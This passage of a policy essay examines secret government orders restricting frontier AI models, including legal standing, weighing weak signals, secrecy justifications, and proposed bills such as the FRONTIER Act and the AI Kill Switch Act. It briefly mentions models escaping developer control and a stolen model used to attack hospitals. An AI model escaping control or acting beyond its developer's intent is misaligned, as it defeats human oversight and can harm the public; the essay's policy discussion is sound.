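| Classified contract | An award notice, and more jobs needing clearance | Routine defense work | No |
| Secrecy order on a patent application | One more order in the yearly total | Not needed, since the subject stays hidden | No |
| Voluntary review | Selected partners get a model early | A cautious, staged launch | No, and there may not be one |

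### Why a leak may not lead to a lawsuit

A person who learns about a secret order still has to get a court to consider it. Federal courts hear only plaintiffs with standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In February 2013 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who believed the government was intercepting their calls with foreigners lacked standing because their fear was too speculative. They had sued partly to get the evidence of surveillance that they needed to establish standing.

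Because of Snowden's leak, an appeals court accepted in 2015 that the government had collected the ACLU's records. The order he leaked named a division of Verizon, and the ACLU was a Verizon customer. A leak that described the collection program without naming a company might not have been enough.

Even a plaintiff with standing can lose because of the state secrets privilege. In 2004 the government accidentally gave lawyers for an Islamic charity, Al-Haramain, a classified document that apparently showed it had wiretapped them. An appeals court held in 2007 that they could not use the document, or even their memories of it, to prove their case. In 2022 the Supreme Court let the government block testimony about a CIA prison in Poland that newspapers and a European court had already described. The majority reasoned that official confirmation could do harm that press reports had not. That reasoning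 is fair for relations with a foreign intelligence service but seems less persuasive for an order to an American software company. Still, judges usually defer heavily to the government on such questions.

Legion LegalTech could point to a concrete injury in June 2026, which it called immediate, irreparable and existential, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. No customer could point to such an injury from a model held back before launch. The laboratory would clearly have standing, so a court challenge would depend on its willingness to bring one.

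### Putting weak signals together

Most signals have innocent explanations, so an outsider has to combine several. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much combining them can help. The numbers here are invented.

Suppose a secret order is behind 2 percent of delayed frontier launches, or 20 out of every 1,000. Suppose also that laboratories start advertising many jobs that need clearances in 60 percent of the delays with an order and 10 percent of those without one. The advertisements would then appear in 12 of the 20 delays with an order and 98 of the other 980. Seeing them would therefore raise the probability of a secret order from 2 percent to about 11 percent, or 12 in 110.

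Next, the laboratory stops publishing on a subject it used to write about. Say this is four times likelier under an order (40 percent against 10 percent) and independent of the hiring. About 5 of the 12 launches remain, and about 10 of the 98. The probability is now about 33 percent. The same answer comes from multiplying the starting odds by the strength of each signal:

2 : 98 × 6 × 4 = 48 : 98, or about 33 percent.

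Even after two fairly strong signals, the innocent explanation is therefore still twice as likely as the secret order. To be 95 percent confident of an order, the outsider would need another independent signal almost 40 times more likely with an order than without one. An authentic copy of the letter would be enough, but very little else would. The result also depends on the starting figure, which nobody outside government knows. If the true share were 0.2 percent, the same two signals would raise the probability of an order to only about 5 percent.

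The most common mistake is to count correlated signals as independent evidence. A laboratory that wins an ordinary defense contract might both hire people with clearances and move its researchers to work they can't publish. Suppose such contracts explain much of the hiring, so that 40 percent of the 98 innocent laboratories also publish less, instead of 10 percent. That leaves 39 innocent laboratories alongside the same 5 real cases, and the probability is still about 11 percent. The second signal seems to confirm the first but adds nothing. Five news articles that rely on one anonymous official have the same problem.

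Checking many signals also increases the risk of a false alarm. If each of ten independent signals appears by chance in 10 percent of innocent laboratories, about 65 percent of those laboratories will show at least one.

Seeing nothing unusual is also only weak evidence that nothing is happening. If the laboratory had not advertised any of those jobs, the chance of a secret order would have fallen only from 2 percent to 0.9 percent.

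### Released products and internal models

Premise 5 is that outsiders would not learn of a covert change in time to contest it. This looks false for products already on sale whenever the order removes something people use, as the June 2026 shutdown and Apple's removal of a setting suggest. Outsiders would have more trouble detecting a subtle change, such as slightly worse answers about one kind of software, which a developer could pass off as routine maintenance.

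A covert change is harder to detect in a product that has not launched yet. Outsiders would probably see that the launch was delayed but not why, and the weakened model might already be on sale by the time an employee talked or a filing appeared.

A covert change would be hardest to detect in models that a company uses only internally. Rosen and O'Brien write in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* that frontier developers first deploy their most capable models inside the company and never release some of them. Outsiders can't question these models or look for missed launch dates and customer complaints. Satellite images of the data centers would look the same whether the company was training a model for medical research or for breaking into computers, so almost all the evidence would have to come from people.

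The number of people who know about a covert change may also shrink. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly do its research. If officials redirected a project with 200 engineers, many of them would ask why, but officials would need to tell far fewer people if five engineers and many AI agents were doing the same work.

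Independent evaluators who work inside a laboratory could partly make up for this. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's filing, suggests that Anthropic is willing to accept such evaluators even if its rivals are not. An evaluator with regular access might notice that a model had lost an ability between two tests, or that a project had suddenly stopped. But the company would still control much of what the evaluator could publish, and if the government had classified the order, the evaluator could face the same penalties as anyone else for revealing it.

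## Whether secret interpretation can be justified, and what would limit it

If outsiders rarely learn of a secret legal interpretation in time to contest it, it matters a great deal whether officials had good reasons to hide it. Their defenders offer several reasons, most of which justify some secrecy for a short time, but not the seven or ten years that officials have kept such interpretations hidden.

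### When the law gives away the secret

Suppose OLC concludes that a statute lets the government plant hidden flaws in model weights that it expects foreign spies to steal. Any spy who read the opinion would know to check the weights, so publishing it would ruin the operation. In *Deep Secrecy*, Pozen (2010) observes that learning what a president believes he may do often shows what he is likely to do. He offers this as a reason to disclose legal interpretations, but a foreign intelligence service could make the same inference.

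Most legal interpretations reveal much less. The redacted ruling on the data center company still showed that the government had lost an argument about a definition. In June 2026 the legal grounds for the Anthropic order became public within four days, while Amazon's full report on the jailbreak stayed private. Pozen borrows a distinction from the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, who would let governments keep "particular secrets" about sources and targets but not "general secrets" about broader plans and goals. A secret interpretation of a statute is usually a general secret.

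The phone records program is a harder example. If the government had announced that everyone's records were "relevant", it would have revealed that the NSA was collecting them. But publishing that reading would have revealed the program only because the reading was so broad, and the public has a particularly strong claim to debate a reading that affects nearly every phone customer.

### Speed and private advice

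Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the security of frontier laboratories as its own responsibility and not leave it to private business decisions. If they are right, a president may have to act within hours of an attack, long before anyone could publish a rule and invite comments. That urgency is a good reason to act first and publish later, but it doesn't explain why Yoo's surveillance opinion stayed secret for more than nine years.

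The argument that lawyers need privacy to give candid advice also justifies less secrecy than its defenders want. Judges exchange drafts in private and then publish their decisions, and OLC could do the same. According to *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020), a Yale Law Journal article, giving public reasons can improve decisions, deter abuses and keep officials closer to the law. A defender of OLC could reply that lawyers who expect hostile readers will advise by telephone and leave no record. That risk is real, but it is a better reason to protect drafts and abandoned theories than to hide the final opinion.

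People also can't obey or contest a rule they don't know about, which is part of what troubles Kutz about secret law. In the invented case, the laboratory that receives the order can at least comply with it. A rival doesn't know that opening a model to the public now counts as exporting technical data, so it might spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model it won't be allowed to release.

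### Deference in emergencies

In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule make the best-known case for trusting the executive in a crisis. Their thesis, restated in *Originalism and Emergencies* (Vermeule and Posner, 2007), is that courts should defer to the executive and legislative branches during emergencies. On this view, judges know less about the threat than officials do and work more slowly, so they should uphold almost any measure with a rational basis, even though some of those measures will turn out to be mistakes.

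*Foolish Deference*, a critical review from the Brennan Center, lists three objections that the book addresses: officials panic, elected majorities put the burdens on minorities, and each emergency leaves the executive permanently stronger. The review describes the book's answers as cogent but predicts that many readers will remain uneasy. Higgs's history of American government gives some support to the last objection, at least for economic powers.

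The book's opening says that in an emergency "the executive acts, Congress acquiesces, and courts defer", and that once the danger fades, judges become bolder and "soul searching begins". In *Online Symposium*, Fisher (2007), a specialist on presidential war powers who is otherwise skeptical of the book, accepts this description as largely right.

But the later correction depends on publicity, since judges can't become bolder about an interpretation that nobody brings to them. The surveillance court kept renewing the phone records orders in secret, but the government lost on appeal within two years of Snowden's leak. One can therefore accept Posner and Vermeule's whole case for deference and still object to secret interpretation. Courts and legislators lack information partly because officials withhold it, which is a better reason to brief them in closed session than to tell them even less.

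### Secrets the public knows exist

Rudesill's distinction between shallow and deep secrets comes from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who introduced it in 1988 for private dealings such as contracts. Pozen adapted it to government. In Pozen's version, a small group of similar officials hides the existence of a deep secret, so nobody else can check what they do with it. Citizens know that a shallow secret is being kept from them and can roughly estimate what it is. Most secrets fall between the two, and Pozen places them by asking four questions.

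| Pozen's question | The classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409 | An undisclosed export letter about an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| How many people know that something is hidden? | Anyone who has read the order | Perhaps a few dozen |
| What sorts of people? | Officials, developers, legislators and reporters | Commerce officials, and the company's executives and lawyers |
| How much do they know? | The benchmark tests hacking ability, and the NSA director sets the threshold | Outsiders know nothing |
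| When do they find out? | The day Trump signed the order | After the launch, or never |

Pozen values disclosure most when it comes while outsiders can still affect the decision. He would call an assassination plot a deep secret even if the public learned of it right after the killing. By the same standard, an export letter that leaked the week after a weakened model went on sale would still have been a deep secret.

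People can at least argue about a shallow secret. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) could list what the public did not know about the White House's review framework, including which models it covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Protect Democracy could sue for the document because it knew the document existed. Pozen points out that lawsuits and information requests are nearly useless against deep secrets, since a requester has to describe what to look for. He adds that they may even push officials toward deeper secrecy to avoid such requests.

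However, Jenny-Brooke Condon, a law professor at Seton Hall University, warns that shallow secrets can also conceal illegal conduct. The boat-strike memo has been a shallow secret since October 2025, and the strikes continued.

Pozen doubts that secret laws are ever very deep, because officials must show them to the people who enforce them. That is reassuring for a surveillance program with a large staff, but less so for a letter to one laboratory.

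### A stolen model that thieves could use within hours

At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, an AI lab discovers that thieves have copied a model that can break into hospital networks. The thieves have rented servers from an American cloud company under a false name, and they could have the model running by 8 a.m. Officials want the company to freeze the account without warning the customer.

IEEPA would let the government send the instruction under the 2015 cyber emergency if the account involved a foreign interest, but nobody knows who the thieves are. At 4 a.m. the government's lawyers decide that it may presume that a customer using a false name is foreign, which is a new and debatable reading of the law.

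Secrecy is easy to defend that morning. If officials announced the presumption at 5 a.m., they would reveal that they were looking for someone, even if they named no company or account. The thieves could then move the weights elsewhere. The usual advice to publish the law and hide the facts fails here because the date of publication is a clue. A judge asked to rule at that hour should probably defer to the officials, as Posner and Vermeule recommend.

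Critics reasonably reply that the government should have published the presumption years earlier. Thieves already expect an American company to freeze a stolen model if it finds one, so they would learn little from the rule. Even if the government didn't publish it in advance, the reason for secrecy weakens quickly, because by Monday either the freeze has worked or the thieves have used the model. Investigators may need to keep the identities of the account and the cloud company secret for months, but the government could soon publish the presumption. It affects every customer who rents servers under a false name, including dissidents hiding from foreign governments.

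Suppose that on the same weekend officials also secretly order the laboratory to remove hacking abilities from its next model, due in three months. Weakening that model does nothing to recover the stolen one, even if the theft makes the order feel urgent. Officials have three months to explain their legal theory to a court, so the argument from speed doesn't apply.

Pozen suggests that hiding a policy's existence is less objectionable when officials have clear authority, face a crisis, pursue a narrow and uncontroversial aim, and would cause severe harm by disclosing it. They should also admit what they did as fully and quickly as possible afterward. The freeze fits these conditions well except for its doubtful authority, while the order about the next model fits most of them poorly. Nearly any secret interpretation will have trouble meeting the condition of clear authority, because officials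 who have it seldom need a bold new reading of the law.

When officials can't share a secret with the public, Pozen wants them to share it with Congress, or else with other agencies, or at least with more people in their own agency. Even at 4 a.m., the lawyers could call a colleague in another department. Yoo worked without that kind of check, and BIS skipped interagency review before the June letter to Anthropic.

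### Publication, expiry, notice and review

The USA Freedom Act of 2015 already requires officials to review each surveillance court opinion that contains a significant interpretation of law and to release as much of it as practicable. If national security prevents any release, they must publish an unclassified summary of the interpretation. Congress could extend this duty to OLC opinions and to agency interpretations that restrict AI models. The likely weakness is that the same officials would decide which interpretations were significant, and they could write summaries too vague to be useful.

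Pozen also describes law professor Heidi Kitrosser's proposal to require the president to publish a notice whenever he changes, suspends or waives a published executive order. AI developers could then rely on the disclaimer about licensing in Executive Order 14409 until a notice appeared. But government lawyers would also interpret the duty to publish. Under a similar proposal Pozen discusses, the attorney general would tell Congress each time he read a statute narrowly to avoid a constitutional problem. Pozen notes that an attorney general could secretly read the reporting law narrowly for the same reason.

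Jonathan Manes's article *Secret Law* (2018) proposes a more modest principle, that there should be no secrets about the scope of secret law. BIS could publish a quarterly count of its letters about AI models and the legal provisions it cited, without naming any company. This would turn a deep secret into a shallow one, because the public would know that the letters existed but not their full contents. However, there are so few frontier laboratories that if the count were one, reporters would call all of them to find the recipient, and officials might cite that as a reason not to publish.

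Expiry dates would deal with secret opinions that stay in the files for decades. A secret interpretation could lapse after 90 days unless the attorney general published it or signed a renewal. But renewal tends to become routine, as it has for national emergencies and patent secrecy orders. A stricter rule would allow one renewal and then require publication. Even then, 90 days is long enough to delay a launch, and officials could let one opinion lapse and adopt a nearly identical one.

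Notice to Congress is the oldest of these remedies. A 2008 amendment to FISA requires the attorney general to give four congressional committees any surveillance court decision that contains a significant interpretation of the Act. Pozen is hopeful about Congress because it contains rival parties, each with a reason to expose the other's misconduct. The phone records program is a reason not to expect too much from notice, since Wyden received it and could do little except hint at what he had learned.

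Fast judicial review happens only if someone requests it, and a laboratory that wants to stay on good terms with the Commerce Department may not. Congress could instead require officials to submit to a judge, within a week, every secret order that restricts a model, even if the company doesn't object. The USA Freedom Act offers a partial precedent, because it lets the surveillance court appoint an outside lawyer to argue against the government when a case raises a new legal question. The court can decline to appoint one, and judges might approve nearly everything. But officials would at least have to write down their reasoning and defend it to someone who doesn't work for them.

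### Bills that would authorize temporary restrictions

Congress could reduce the temptation to stretch old statutes by giving officials a clear power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. Rasser wrote *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) after the 18-day shutdown of Anthropic's models, and several members of Congress have drafted bills.

The most detailed of these is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve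 help with certain weapons, harmful conduct without human oversight, or a model escaping control.

If such a risk is present or impending, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a developer's work on the model, including its internal use. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains the procedure:

- A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days.
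- A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding.
- Every order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it.
- The developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.
- Congress would receive every order, along with a report twice a year.

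This is much better than the June letter to Anthropic. But the summary mentions no duty to publish an order, so the government could still restrict an unreleased model without the public knowing. According to PolicyRisk (2026), a bill tracker, the bill would also exempt outside reviewers' assessment reports to the government from freedom-of-information requests.

The bill would give only limited help with the stolen model. A developer would have to report the theft, but an emergency order could restrict only the developer's own work and could not bind the thieves or the cloud company renting them servers. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", and a secret OLC opinion could expand what counts as lawful.

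The bill would make these orders the exclusive means for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress used similar language in FISA, and Yoo concluded in secret that the president could ignore it. A lawyer could also make a less bold argument. The June letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models, which could be treated as a separate ground that the bill doesn't cover.

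*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the think tank Center for American Progress, proposes a better safeguard: disclosure, access to courts and perhaps a congressional override for any restriction on a model, "regardless of the authority used". Officials could then not avoid disclosure by choosing a different statute. An override might achieve less, since a president could veto it.

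In early September, LegiScan's page for the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action since the day the bill was introduced and referred to two House committees.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order a developer to do so. The trigger is a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend (Rozen, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026). The sponsors had in mind OpenAI's escaped models and the attack on Hugging Face. But a stolen model that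 attacks a hospital on a thief's instructions is also doing something its developer did not intend, so lawyers could dispute how far this bill reaches too.

Both bills came after the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in early June. The draft would override state laws on AI development for three years, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call. According to the forum post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the FRONTIER Act grew out of this draft but omits its industry-wide whistleblower protections, which employees could not sign away. This omission is serious because an employee may be the only person able to reveal a covert change to a model that a company uses internally.

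Dario Amodei asked for a broader law in his November 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. He also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor, though he opposes a general pause. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let a leading company shape the rules in its own favor. Amodei's company does have an interest in the outcome, having spent much of 2026 fighting the government's use of older laws. If Congress openly gave officials the power to block training, they would have less reason to look for that power in the Defense Production Act, and evaluators inside the laboratories might notice if officials used it secretly.
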